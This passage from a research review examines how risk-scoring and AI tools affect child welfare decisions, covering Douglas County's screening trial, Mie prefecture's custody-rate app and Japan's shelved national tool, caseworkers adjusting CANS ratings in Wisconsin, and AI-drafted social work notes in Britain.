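They estimated β at −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04 (p = 0.72), so each extra point on the score went with about 2% lower odds of an investigation. That is practically no relationship, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial one. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from about −0.10 to 0.06, which means that from a score of 1 to a score of 20, the odds could fall to a sixth or triple.

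Even a precise estimate of zero would not prove that the scores had no influence. The allegation, which the score leaves out, largely determines whether a team investigates. In the 2016–17 referrals, staff who did not have the tool screened in 46% of children with a score of 1 and fewer than 60% of those with a score of 20, so the score and the screening decision were already only weakly related. The transcripts are better evidence because they show what each team had decided before it opened the score.

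The recordings come from one wealthy county when the tool was new. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. They also knew that researchers were recording them. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that this made staff censor themselves, since they chatted freely about their private lives, but people can do that and still follow the official procedure more carefully than usual. The county has since updated the tool, and its screening rates fell by 8% to 10% between 2020 and 2025.

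### The randomised trial

The trial began in February 2019, and the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid* describes it as a year-long project. Two or three teams, drawn from about 30 front-line staff and 10 supervisors and managers, met each morning. Before they started, an administrator used an online randomiser to decide which teams would see scores. The other teams worked as usual.

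Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the results in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. According to Eiermann and colleagues' summary, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals but no less likely to close low-risk ones. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which uses a similar tool, cites an earlier version of the trial paper as finding that the score cut the time per referral by about 5%, or about 36 seconds of a 12-minute discussion. The department also reports that staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources.

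The two decisions that changed in the transcripts fit this pattern, because a high score made the team more cautious in both cases. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that staff fear missing a child in danger more than they fear an unnecessary investigation. If so, showing them the score will tend to add investigations of high-scoring families without preventing many investigations of low-scoring ones.

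The trial could not establish whether the score made children safer. Grimon and Mills attribute this to disruption from COVID and to the method of randomisation. Because the trial randomised teams rather than families, a team with the score could review the next referral of a child in the control group. If that team prevented an injury, the benefit would count towards the control group.

Suppose that seeing the score prevents 10 injuries per 1,000 children, that 40% of children are referred again, and that half of these then come before the other kind of team. About 200 of every 1,000 children in the control group would eventually benefit from the score. The control group would therefore have two fewer injuries per 1,000 children, and the measured difference would shrink from 10 to 8. To detect this smaller difference as reliably, the trial would need about 56% more children, because the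 required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference (1/0.8² ≈ 1.56). These figures are illustrative, but the problem is probably worse in practice, since the children referred most often include many in the greatest danger.

New draws do not affect the measurement of each screening decision in the same way. But the same 40 people served on both kinds of team. A caseworker who saw on Monday that long histories produced high scores might pay more attention to history on Tuesday, when there was no score. This too would make the difference between the groups smaller than the tool's real effect.

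### Mornings with a score and afternoons without

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a much larger county in the western United States. The county introduced a score in December 2021, but because of a technical limit in its case management system, only morning teams could see it, so afternoon teams could serve as a comparison group. Each team had an hour for up to four referrals. On morning teams, the supervisor saw the score with a colour on a scale from green to red.

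Their data cover about 130,000 child referrals from October 2020 to September 2023. Vaithianathan led the development of Douglas County's tool, and this county's model appears to be closely related, since both papers describe 221,519 training records and 460 predictors. (They date the records differently.)

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score had small effects, which faded with time. They say staff who had the score investigated fewer low-risk families and assigned more of the families they did investigate to an informal assessment, but their decisions about high-risk families did not change.

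The method they describe in the abstract, difference-in-differences, would estimate the effect as:

(mornings after − mornings before) − (afternoons after − afternoons before)

The subtraction matters because the morning and afternoon sessions may already have differed before the tool was introduced. After the launch, staff screened in 48% of children in the morning and 37% in the afternoon, although the average score was the same. Measuring the tool's effect on this gap requires knowing how large it was before. Haim and Vaithianathan could not calculate the earlier gap because the older timestamps did not reliably separate the two sessions. They acknowledge in their limitations that this made the method impossible.

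Their main results instead come from regressions on much smaller samples, adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the type of referral. One set compares referrals by whether the team used the score, and another by whether the score was available. The table shows the sums of the coefficients from the regressions with all the adjustments.

| Risk category | Change in screening in when the team used the score (6,845 observations) | Change when the score was available (22,792 observations) |
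|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 points | −3.7 points |
| Low | −9.1 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −8.6 | −2.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +1.6 |

Teams chose whether to use the score and may have used it more often for certain kinds of family, so the second comparison is more trustworthy. Both columns suggest somewhat fewer investigations of low-risk families, but the second also suggests more investigations of high-risk families, which contradicts the abstract. The difference between the high and very low categories is statistically significant.

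The claim that using the score shifts families toward informal assessments, the gentler option, is even weaker. Among very low-risk families, use of the score was associated with the opposite: formal investigations were about 6 points higher and informal assessments about 8 points lower. The results on later referrals also conflict, so the study does not establish whether families were better off. The paper is a conference draft, and a revision may resolve some of these problems.

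Its evidence on colour adds usefully to the Douglas transcripts. The researchers compared referrals just below and just above the point where the display changed from orange to red. The estimated risk was almost the same, but staff investigated more of the red referrals and sent more of them to a formal investigation. This suggests that the display can affect decisions independently of the risk. However, crossing from very low to low risk made an investigation less likely, which is hard to explain and may mean that some of these differences are due to chance.

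### Why an effect might fade

Haim and Vaithianathan include no table showing that the effects shrank over time. If the effects did shrink, it does not appear to be because staff stopped opening the tool, since recorded use increased.

Staff may have learned to predict the score. Workers in Douglas County could already guess that a family with 29 earlier records would score high, and a score that everyone expects is unlikely to change a decision. That could be a success if the tool taught staff to give a family's history its proper weight. But staff might equally have opened the tool because they were supposed to and then ignored the score. The model may also have become less accurate as the pandemic changed which families people reported.

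If staff have learned from the tool, it has worked, but if the model is inaccurate, it needs retraining. To find out which explanation is right, an agency could withhold the score for a random group of referrals a year or two after launch and ask teams to guess it. In Allegheny County, the racial gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then widened again, which is another reason to keep measuring.

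Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider investigating high-risk families by default, as Allegheny County does, partly because the score predicted removals better than staff decisions did. That test favours the score, because the model is built to predict removal. A default would give the score more influence, but it would be a mistake if staff had good reasons for setting the score aside.

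### Sound judgement or wasted information?

In some of the Douglas County meetings, the workers were clearly right to set the score aside. A family whose social worker already visits every week may not need a second investigation, however high the score. At other times, they probably ignored useful information. For example, dismissing a 19 because of alcohol doesn't identify a flaw in the score, since the model never counted alcohol.

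It is a worse sign that the workers criticized the model for relying too heavily on history only when they disagreed with its score. If a model has this flaw, its low score for a family with no history is suspect whether or not the team wants to investigate. The workers may have been defending their decisions more than assessing the model, although a busy team also has little reason to discuss a decision that nobody disputes.

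The procedure probably encouraged this. The team saw the score only after spending ten minutes reaching a consensus, so changing course meant telling colleagues that they had all been wrong. When Vaithianathan and colleagues ran practice meetings about three months before the launch, staff agreed that the scores helped them think more critically, and several times said they would have thought differently without one. They had also made provisional decisions before seeing those scores, but the cases were old and the exercise invited them to reconsider. The county knew that showing the score earlier might reduce confirmation bias, but it was more worried about automation bias.

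*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national records from 2010 to 2023, gives that fear some support. It finds that agencies that adopted algorithms confirmed a much smaller share of allegations, though they did not investigate more families. It argues that workers who are short of time defer to the tool. National records cannot show what a worker was thinking, and the drop could have other causes, such as a change in the kinds of family investigated. The Douglas County teams had 12 minutes per referral and showed almost no deference, but they had colleagues to argue with, which a lone screener may not.

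The transcripts are more consistent with the larger Colorado trial than they seem. In that trial, hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell even though teams did not favour high-scoring children for investigation, so a regression like the one in Douglas County would not have detected the benefit. The trial teams' notes also changed so little that someone reading 207 discussions might not notice the difference.

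Timing may explain part of the difference. Teams in the larger county had the score while they were still deciding, so it could save them some of the work of piecing together the family's past. Douglas County's teams had already done that work by the time they saw the score. The supervisors Baron and colleagues studied in Northampton County also had more ways to respond to a high score than Douglas County's teams, which could only investigate or close the referral.

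The tool may still have been useful, even though it changed few decisions. Serious harm is rare, so changing one decision in fifty could be worthwhile if it sent an investigator to a child who needed one. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children in the two referrals that changed, or those whose teams explained away a score of 19, so nobody knows which of these decisions turned out well.

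## Japan: a child's death in Mie and a national tool that failed its test

After a girl died in Mie, a prefecture in central Japan, a committee traced what had followed the decision to leave her at home. It found that staff had barely used their AI system. Newspapers reported in 2023 that the system had given her a "custody rate" of 39%, and many readers concluded that staff had left her in danger because they trusted the software.

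In Japan, child consultation centres receive reports of abuse and decide whether to take a child from home into temporary custody, in principle for up to two months. In fiscal 2022 they handled 214,843 abuse cases and took children into temporary custody because of abuse 29,860 times, or about 14 times per 100 cases. Kishimoto and Kudo (2025), researchers at Osaka University, give these figures in *A Look Back at Media Coverage of AI for Child Abuse Assessment*, where they reconstruct the Mie case and the failure of a separate national tool.

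### How Mie came to use AI

After two babies died from abuse in 2012, Mie introduced a standard risk assessment sheet. Researchers at a national institute later used about 6,000 of the prefecture's case records to build a tablet app. Two centres tried it for a year, and in July 2020 the prefecture extended it to all its centres. Kota Takaoka, who led the research, had by then founded a company, AiCAN, to supply the app.

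In a budget document, Mie Prefecture said the AI would draw on the knowledge of veteran staff to help less experienced colleagues. In a national survey from fiscal 2020, AiCAN's *Research on the Use of AI in Responding to Child Abuse* found that about half of the staff at child consultation centres had less than three years' experience.

### What the 39% measured

The app found past cases with similar answers on the risk assessment sheet and showed how often staff had taken those children into custody. A figure of 39% meant that staff had taken about 39 of every 100 similar children into custody. It did not show whether those 39 had needed custody or whether the other 61 had been safe at home.

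The girl's figure was probably high compared with other cases, though a reader who saw only that it was below half could easily have found it reassuring. Takaoka's fiscal 2019 report, *Building a Data Platform for Risk Assessment in Child Abuse Cases*, described a model trained on 6,924 cases to reproduce Mie's past custody decisions and tested on 1,731. Staff had used custody in only 14% of them. The version in use in 2022 may have been different, but if the average was still about 14%, the girl's figure was nearly three times as high.

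Past custody rates also depend on how much space is available. Mie's two shelters had 35 places between them, and Takaoka warned in a follow-up report on the same data project that limited places could force staff to leave children at home whom they would rather take into custody. A system trained on such decisions would learn that similar children usually stay at home. There is no evidence that a lack of space affected the girl's case.

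### The report in February 2022

The fullest account comes from Mie Prefecture's child death review committee (2024), whose five members included a lawyer and a child psychiatrist. The girl's mother gave birth alone at home in February 2019 and eight days later left her at a hospital in Kumamoto that accepts babies anonymously. The girl lived in institutions until March 2021. The centre then returned her to her mother and closed the case the same day.

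On 8 February 2022, the day before the girl's third birthday, her nursery reported bruises on both cheeks and both ears. She said her mother had squeezed and hit her. According to press reports that Kishimoto and Kudo cite, the centre considered the bruises too slight to establish abuse and thought the mother was willing to accept guidance. It decided to leave the girl at home and monitor her.

The system produced the 39% figure the next day. Login records showed no sign that the caseworker or a supervisor had checked the AI's result on the day of the decision, and the review committee concluded that the analysis had hardly been used. Staff mainly used their tablets to share photographs and notes. The committee said that results normally appeared the next day because of how the system was operated, while AiCAN replied that its software was designed to display them immediately. Either way,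 automation bias did not cause the decision, because nobody had yet seen the figure.

The head of the centre said the figure had matched the staff's own sense of the case in February 2022. At a press conference in July 2023, the governor said the AI's output was only a reference and that no percentage required custody or ruled it out. He also said the AI played a large role because more staff were inexperienced. That may have been true of other cases, but it doesn't fit the committee's account of this one.

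### The checks that staff missed

Under national guidance, staff were supposed to visit the child and check that she was safe. Instead, they first asked the mother about the bruises. They spoke to her only at the front door, so they never saw the bed and toy box where the injuries had supposedly happened. She seemed cooperative, and the review committee thought staff had relied too heavily on that impression. It suspected that they underestimated the danger because she came across so much better than they expected from her history.

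Staff ticked "no" on the risk assessment sheet for things they had not checked. This could also have distorted the AI's output, because the system used answers from the sheet to find similar cases. If the correct answers for the girl included more signs of danger, the matching cases would probably have had a higher custody rate. Researchers in Allegheny County recalculated wrong scores from the county's records, but in Mie the correct answers may never have been recorded, because staff had not checked.

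Mie already had a simpler safeguard, a list of 15 grounds for considering custody. The list was part of an assessment procedure in formal use since 2014, according to *Introducing an AI Child Abuse Support System in Mie*, a set of slides from Mie's child consultation centre. The first ground was an injury or bruise above the neck or on the abdomen. In the same slides, the centre put a child's safety ahead of the relationship with the parents and told staff not to fixate on whether a parent had caused the harm. The girl's bruises met the first ground, and the centre's reasons for leaving her at home fitted poorly with the rest of the policy.

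Another ground was losing contact with the child or parent while the centre was working with the family. That began to happen within months. The caseworker changed in spring 2022, and a planned home visit was forgotten. From 11 July the girl did not attend nursery at all. A contractor who monitored families for the centre kept reporting her absence:

| Date | What the nursery told the monitor, or the monitor reported | What the centre did |
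|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | The nursery could not check on the girl and wanted the centre to visit | No visit |
| December 2022 | She had been absent for almost five months, and the nursery asked for help again | Phoned the mother, who did not answer, and checked that the eldest sister was at school |
| February 2023 | The mother's weekly absence messages had stopped | Checked the sister's attendance again |
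| May 2023 | The centre realised it had not been able to see the girl for about 10 months | Told the city to schedule a visit |

A nursery worker saw her playing at home in late January, but nobody from the centre did. She died in hospital on 26 May 2023, aged four, and police arrested her mother the following month on suspicion of injury resulting in death.

The AI figure had not changed in more than a year because staff had not met the family and had nothing new to enter. Her absence should have made them more worried, but it did not change the figure. The nursery's measurements also showed that she had gained almost no weight in about a year and had gone from slightly heavy to slightly thin, which can be a sign of neglect. The agencies never discussed what this meant.

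### The committee's advice on AI

The review committee wanted staff to use the AI more once the software and training had been improved. The prefecture promised to check the AI's risk assessment every time. But the centre's head had found the 39% unsurprising, so seeing it a day earlier would probably not have changed the decision. More usefully, Mie now requires its centres or partner agencies to check on every child with whom a centre is involved, in principle face to face. According to Mie Prefecture's *Final Draft Plan Under the Ordinance to Protect Children from Abuse*, the prefecture also amended its child protection ordinance, effective July 2025, to strengthen training and cooperation between agencies.

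### The national tool

The national tool was a separate product, and AiCAN has said it had no part in its development. In 2019, ministers called for faster work on AI that would judge how urgently a child needed help. From fiscal 2021 the government spent about 1 billion yen on specifications, development and testing, and a prototype was nearly complete by March 2024.

Developers trained the tool on about 5,000 abuse records, whereas the Colorado model had about 500,000. A worker entered 91 items of information, such as whether and where the child was injured and how the parents behaved. The tool then gave scores from 0 to 100, including one for custody and one for the chance of repeated abuse.

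During fiscal 2024, centres in ten local government areas tried the tool on 100 past cases. Senior staff at each centre compared the custody score with their own view of the case. They considered 13 scores too high and 41 too low. In another eight cases, the tool gave a range too wide to be useful. The "60% error rate" comes from these 62 cases.

The Children and Families Agency, which had taken over the project, published these results in December 2024 and said it would postpone the release. Most people heard about the decision only when the Yomiuri newspaper reported on 3 March 2025 that the agency had dropped the tool. Two days later, *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) described the tool as "incorrect in about 60 percent of cases".

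### Why disagreement is not an error rate

To measure an error rate, researchers need to know the right answer, such as whether a child later came to harm, but this test used a senior worker's opinion as the right answer. The workers may well have been right more often than the tool, but the test could not show that. They were also reviewing past cases and may have known how some of them ended.

Judging a probability one case at a time can also make an accurate forecast look wrong. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 children a score of 30, meaning a 30% chance of custody, and staff take 30 of them. The forecast is exactly right for the group, but a senior worker who reads the files might call the score much too low for those 30 children and too high for the other 70. The tool would be useless for choosing between children, but its percentages would not be wrong.

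Two senior workers might also disagree. Kishimoto and Kudo report that in the 2020 survey, only about a tenth of the centres that used risk assessments took steps to keep staff from scoring cases too differently. The same inconsistency could have affected the training records.

The score for repeated abuse would have been easier to test, because researchers could have checked whether new reports came in about the children who had stayed at home. The custody score has no equivalent check for children taken into custody.

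Still, the agency was right to hold the tool back. Senior staff were three times as likely to call a score too low as too high, and the Yomiuri reported very low scores in some serious cases. The agency concluded that centres were unlikely to use the tool and that it might lead to wrong decisions. These could both be true, because experienced staff might ignore a low score that a new colleague would follow, and the government had wanted the tool particularly for new staff.

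The planners had anticipated this problem. After officials consulted Mie and other local governments, slides by Japan's health ministry (2022), *On the Use of AI in Child Abuse Cases*, listed differences between the AI's judgment and the instincts of veteran staff among the main difficulties. A small trial with senior staff at that stage might have exposed the problem before most of the money was spent.

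The Mie case shows that agreement with experts is not enough either. The centre's head thought the 39% score fitted the case, so the score would probably have passed the national test, even though the child died.

### What the tool could not take into account

Some of the disagreement probably arose because senior staff had information that the tool lacked. For most of the 91 items, a worker could enter only whether something was present, so a small bruise and a large one in the same place could produce the same entry. An agency official also told the Yomiuri that the tool left out important items such as weight loss, which would have mattered in a case like the girl's in Mie.

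Staff already found the form too long, and outside experts advised that the existing questions were not enough but that adding more was unrealistic. The agency decided to work towards a tool that could learn from ordinary written notes, where a caseworker might already have described the size of a bruise. When the design began in 2021, the language models that could make this practical were not yet in wide use.

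Free text would not solve the problem of learning from past custody decisions, especially now that the rules have changed. Judges began reviewing the start of temporary custody in fiscal 2025, according to the Children and Families Agency's *Outline of the Fiscal 2025 Budget Request*. Older records date from when centres made these decisions without that review. A judge also could not tell from a high past custody rate among similar children why this child needs protection.

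### The 2026 tender

The agency then included a more modest national tool in its supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. It would transcribe and summarise interviews and phone calls to reduce the time staff spend on records. On 22 January 2026, the agency invited bids to put "nationwide unified tools utilizing AI" for child consultation centres on the government's cloud, and to work on a system for sharing information about children in need of protection. Bids were due by 27 March 2026, and the contract runs until 31 March 2027. The notice, the Children and Families Agency's *Design and development work related to the renewal of the information sharing* (2026), does not specify what the tools will do. The earlier budget suggests they will transcribe interviews and calls, but the agency has not ruled out another attempt at risk scores.

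Kishimoto and Kudo recommend that agencies decide before development what results would make them stop, because Japanese officials find it hard to cancel a project once it has begun. For a transcription tool, an agency could set a maximum number of mistakes per summary.

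## A midwestern US agency: scoring children's trauma

In Mie, staff distorted a risk assessment by ticking "no" for things they had not checked. Caseworkers at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin deliberately changed ratings, sometimes to get a child help and sometimes to get a foster parent more money. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, studied the agency from August 2019 to March 2020. The agency, a private non-profit under contract to the state, served about 900 families and 1,300 children in a large metropolitan area. Its work begins after state investigators have confirmed maltreatment, so its staff deal with where foster children live and what help they get.

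The lead researcher sat in on 55 meetings. Fifteen were planning meetings from the first 45 days of a case, and 40 were about finding a child a permanent home. The team also interviewed 20 staff, but no children or parents. The paper's percentages are the share of interviewees who raised a theme, and they are only rough, since both 16 and 18 out of 20 are reported as 80%. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) extended the fieldwork to two years and 80 meetings in the same child welfare system. Many of its interview quotations are the same, so it adds detail more than independent confirmation.

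### From ratings to placement and pay

The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment is a form on which a caseworker rates about 100 items from 0 to 3. The items cover what has happened to the child, such as neglect or violence at home, and how the child is coping, including grief, sleep, school and behaviour. A 1 means "watchful waiting", and a 2 or 3 on a need generally calls for action. The worker completes the form within 30 days of a child's arrival in a foster home and again every six months. Ratings normally describe the previous 30 days.

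The assessment's developers wanted to help the people around a child agree on what the child needs. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *CANS Desk Guide* (2023) describes three sets of fixed rules that the state also applies to the ratings. One determines whether the child should see a mental health professional. Another gives the child a level of need from 1 to 6 and recommends a type of placement, from a basic foster home up to a residential care centre. The last calculates a supplement to the foster parents' pay. The software adds up the items rated 2 or 3 on a marked list and multiplies the total by a set dollar amount. A rating of 1 adds nothing, so moving a marked item from 1 to 2 raises the payment.

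The supplement is added to a basic rate, which for most foster homes is $495 a month for a child aged 5 to 11, according to the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families (2026). A sensible argument for it is that a child with greater needs takes more of a foster parent's time. Wisconsin seems to have planned from the start to link CANS to pay, although Saxena and colleagues say the pay calculation repurposes a tool meant for communication. A 2011 rule notice published by the Wisconsin Legislature describes a law that required foster care rates to match the needs of the child. By 2019, 17 of the 20 interviewees thought of CANS as the "rate-setting tool".

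Other states may face the same problem. *Improving Outcomes for Children and Families in California's Foster Care System* (2024), a proposal from the California Department of Social Services, would also use CANS in setting foster care rates.

### A crisis outside the 30-day window

One staff member told the researchers about a foster child who went into what she called "manic depression" every year around the holidays. One of the foster parents then had to quit work to care for the child full time. Staff knew the crisis was coming, so they raised the ratings in advance, even though the child was doing fine when they completed the form.

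Suppose this child is assessed in late October and late April. The table compares the ratings the worker would give by going strictly by the previous 30 days with those the worker would give by planning ahead.

| Time of year | How the child is | Rating based on the past 30 days | Rating raised in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October | Well | Low | High |
| December | In crisis, needs full-time care | No assessment due | No assessment due |
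| Late April | Well | Low | Low |

Under the strict approach, the worker would never record the crisis, and the foster parents would get no extra money for it. The rules allow a new assessment at any time, so the worker could ask for one in December. But by then the foster parent would already have lost wages, and a family that could not afford the loss might have asked the agency to move the child.

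The state's rules may have allowed the change, although the staff member believed that CANS had no way to account for the crisis. The department's August 2019 guidance, *Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) Tool Frequently Asked Questions*, let workers look beyond the 30 days and advised them to explain why in a note. Its example was a child who had sexually assaulted a younger sibling and was about to leave a closely supervised residential centre. The child's recent good behaviour was a poor guide to the risk in an ordinary home. A child who falls ill every December is a similar case, so the raised rating was arguably more accurate than the one it replaced.

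### Changes for money and for lack of beds

Some of the other changes are much harder to justify under the rules. A supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child and demanded the same for the next, whatever that child's needs. Caseworkers felt they had to find ratings that would produce that amount. They had reason to agree because good foster homes were scarce and the basic rate was low. If a family gave notice, the child would have to move again, and repeated moves make it harder for children to form lasting relationships. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees acknowledged that staff changed ratings to raise payments, and eight did not consider this unethical.

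As an official alternative, a worker could request an exceptional payment, for example to cover driving a child to therapy, but a supervisor had to approve it. One supervisor said staff rarely thought of this until the form was nearly due. Two data specialists said the agency judged caseworkers partly on whether they submitted the forms on time.

Staff also changed ratings when no residential centre had room for a child the rules recommended sending to one. They lowered the scores to fit a group home or foster home that was not equipped for the child. The state had an official route for this too, which lets an agency place a child in a home certified for a lower level of need if it records the services that will make up the difference. Lowering the score instead hides that the child needs more help than the home can give.

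Even honest scoring can penalise good care. If a foster parent takes a child to therapy and helps the child settle, the child's ratings may fall and reduce the foster parent's supplement. The state partly addresses this in its guidance by telling workers to keep a rating high if the problem would return without the foster parent's efforts, but the payment still drops if the child has really recovered.

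### What the changes do to the records

After a few years of this, a high rating for depression could mean that the child was depressed, that staff expected a crisis, or that a foster parent had asked for more money. A low rating could mean that the child was well or that the residential centre was full. Someone analysing the numbers could not tell which explanation was right without the workers' notes, if there were any.

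The holiday example shows how this could mislead a later study. The child's ratings fall from high in October to low in April, although the child was equally well both times. If the agency had arranged therapy in between, the records would suggest that the therapy had worked. Therapy can also raise the ratings at first. The agency's clinical therapist said that children's behaviour often gets worse when they begin to work through trauma. Staff who looked only at the scores might therefore end a treatment just as it was starting to help.

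Inflated ratings can also affect children directly, because they lead to services as well as money. A case manager described a child who did not need therapy but was asked in a session why they were so sad. The child answered, "I'm not sad." Saxena and colleagues argue that unneeded services add to children's trauma because the children are repeatedly told that something is wrong with them. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure it.

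The child's own account could correct some of these errors. The state's guidance recommends including children in the assessment where appropriate, and workers are supposed to gather information from several people who know the child. But staff told the researchers that high caseloads left them time to speak only to the foster parents, whose pay depends on the ratings.

### The agency's own team process

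The agency had developed another tool, called Seven Essential Ingredients or 7ei, as part of a programme of trauma-informed care. A team discusses each child under seven headings:

- Prevalence: what traumatic events the child has been through
- Impact: how those events affect the child now
- Perspective shift: whether carers see the connection between the trauma and the child's behaviour
- Regulation: what triggers severe distress and what to do about it
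- Relationships: whether the child has strong ones
- Reasons to be: the child's sense of identity, purpose and connection to family and culture
- Caregiver capacity: whether carers understand their role and have support

The team scores the headings and tracks them over time. Only the member who runs the meeting learns the scoring rules, so that the others can talk freely. If the score for regulation falls, the team consults a clinical supervisor. The agency's managers chose not to combine the seven scores into a total because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate a single number.

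Teams made the most important judgements through discussion: which headings mattered most for the child, why the child was struggling, and what to do next. They spent more time on what had happened to a child who was new to care, and concentrated on triggers and identity if the child had moved several times. Some suggestions did not involve a professional service. For example, one staff member said a family might do something new together, such as a picnic or sport.

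Another described a boy who "completely shut down" in a five-bedroom house with well-off foster parents. Staff found his aunt in Chicago, who had two bedrooms and five other children, and he thrived with her. Staff would not have chosen her home using a placement level based on training and resources, but they could have by discussing his ties to family and culture.

For the child with the holiday crisis, the people at a 7ei meeting could identify the trigger in October and plan for it without pretending the child was already ill. But they could not cover the foster parent's lost wages. The agency could do that only through CANS or an exceptional payment, so it needed both systems.

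Seventeen of the 20 interviewees valued 7ei, though 11 said it added to a heavy workload. Staff told the researchers that an independent study had found better results for children whose teams used 7ei, but only the programme director could locate the study. Even if its findings are right, the improvement could have come from the training and specialist supervision that the agency introduced with 7ei.

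The comparison between the two tools is also less fair than it looks, because the state required CANS and tied money to it, while nobody's pay depended on 7ei. If Wisconsin paid foster parents according to a child's score for regulation, staff would probably start changing that score too.

### Deficits and strengths

Saxena and colleagues call CANS deficit-based, because it concentrates on what is wrong with a child or family, and 7ei strengths-based, because it focuses on resources to build on. They acknowledge that neither label fits perfectly. The CANS form for older children has 17 items on strengths, including friendships, talents and optimism. The 2023 version of the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) Foster Care* form also covers the current carer's empathy with the child, although one supervisor had complained that CANS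 could not capture empathy. 7ei, though called strengths-based, starts with the trauma a child has suffered.

The larger difference is in how people use the ratings. Under CANS, more problems bring more money, so everyone has a reason to look for them. In 7ei, when a score shows a weak relationship, people discuss how to strengthen it.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* reviews similar criticism of predictive risk models, which researchers say focus on the risk of maltreatment and leave out what families do well. This objection is stronger when a caseworker is planning support than when a hotline screener is looking for danger. Strengths can also mislead staff, as in Mie, where they gave too much weight to a mother's apparent cooperation. Saxena and colleagues think agencies need both approaches, first assessing risk and then considering what would help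 the family.

### What carries over to machine learning

CANS uses rules that people wrote. It does not learn from past cases or estimate the chance of a later event, so it makes no forecasts that researchers could test as they have tested the Colorado and Allegheny scores. Its results are also easy to influence, because a worker who knows that the supplement counts ratings of 2 and above knows exactly what to change. The Colorado and Allegheny scores do not set anyone's pay, and a worker has far fewer ways to influence a model that draws hundreds of features from a database, although some Allegheny screeners experimented by adding and removing family members.

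Machine learning has the same problem with altered records and can make it worse. In Wisconsin, changing a child's ratings affects that child's results but not the rules. If a model were trained on the same ratings, the changes would also affect its results for other children.

This could matter for a newer kind of model, which predicts which young people will need help to keep a placement from breaking down. Chor and colleagues (2025), whose abstract appears in the National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography, built such models from the records of 12,621 young people in a large midwestern state. For the 100 young people with the highest predicted need, their best models were about ten times as precise as the baseline. Emotional and behavioural needs were among the most important predictors. If caseworkers there had raised their ratings of these needs to support struggling foster homes,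 the ratings might still predict breakdown quite well, because they would reflect the worker's concern about the home. But a manager could easily misread the result as a finding about the child's mental health.

### Evidence on trauma-informed practice

Very little direct evidence exists on whether AI makes child welfare work more or less trauma-informed. The National Children's Advocacy Center's bibliography, dated April 2026, lists ten publications from 2025 and 2026. None of their abstracts mentions measuring whether a tool affected how often children had to repeat their stories, families' distress, their trust in workers, or whether they stopped engaging. Studies outside the bibliography may have measured these outcomes.

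Some of the ten publications make arguments about these effects. Agbana (2025) warns that models nobody can inspect may undermine trust. Van Katwyk and colleagues (2026) argue that predictive tools can deepen harm to marginalised communities and that the people affected should lead the tools' design. The publications that report measurements mostly cover how well a model predicts.

| Possible effect | Closest evidence from the Wisconsin agency | What would measure it |
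|---|---|---|
| Repeated questioning | A case manager's story of a child in unneeded therapy | How many times adults ask a child about the same event |
| Distress | The researchers' argument about unneeded services | Children's and parents' own ratings, before and after |
| Trust | Staff accounts of their relationships with children | Families' answers to someone outside the agency |
| Disengagement | None | Missed visits and refused services |

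The evidence on trust comes from another of the agency's tools, a checklist for signs of sex trafficking. Staff had to refer any child with three "at-risk" signs, or one more serious sign, to a specialist team, which assigned a new case manager. A 12-year-old boy with a history of sexual trauma met several criteria, and the workers who had known him for years had to report him even though they thought they understood his behaviour. Losing a trusted adult could hurt such a child. But 14 of the 20 interviewees said the checklist had taught staff to notice warning signs. The researchers did not follow the children to see whether the referrals had protected them.

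Even the direction of some effects is hard to predict. An accurate AI-written record could spare a child from describing an assault to a second worker, but a child who knows that software is recording might say less to the first worker. Researchers have asked some parents for their opinions of risk scores, but people's opinions of a tool don't establish what happens when an agency uses it. The Colorado trial used hospital records to look for physical harm. In a similar trial, researchers could also interview families in both groups and count missed visits, which would show whether a tool that improved decisions had made families less willing to accept help.

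## England and Scotland: AI-written notes of social work meetings

The Wisconsin caseworkers chose every rating themselves, even the ones they inflated, but in many British councils software now writes the first draft of the record and the social worker corrects it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the effects of AI on society, found that 85 local authorities were using AI transcription tools in social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These tools do not score anyone, but a note of a home visit can become evidence about a family, and the child may read it decades later, so a false sentence can do lasting harm.

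### From a home visit to a case record

Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural council in south-west Scotland, uses Magic Notes, a tool made by Beam. Stephen Morgan, who runs the council's social work services, explained the process in a February 2026 CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The worker explains the tool to the family, asks for consent and puts a phone on the table to record. The software transcribes the recording. The worker then chooses a template, such as a case note or a supervision record, and the software drafts a document to fit it.

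The worker edits the draft and copies it into the council's case system. Magic Notes cannot enter anything there, and Morgan said he would refuse to use it if it could. Line managers are supposed to check the quality of the finished records. Beam deletes the transcript within 90 days. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, an official description of the tool's use in adult social care, sets out much the same steps. But some councils are considering software that would move the text into the case system automatically, which would remove one of the points where a worker has to look at it.

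Mistakes can enter at every step, and fewer people can catch them as the process goes on.

| Step | What can go wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Several people talk at once, or a child says less because of the phone | The worker, who was there |
| Transcript | Wrong names, or words nobody spoke | The worker, while the visit is fresh |
| Draft | Invented or irrelevant content, or important facts left out | The worker, or the family if someone shows them the draft |
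| Editing | The worker skims the draft and misses a mistake | A manager, if the mistake looks odd on the page |
| Filing | The supplier deletes the transcript | The child or a relative, years later, with nothing to compare |

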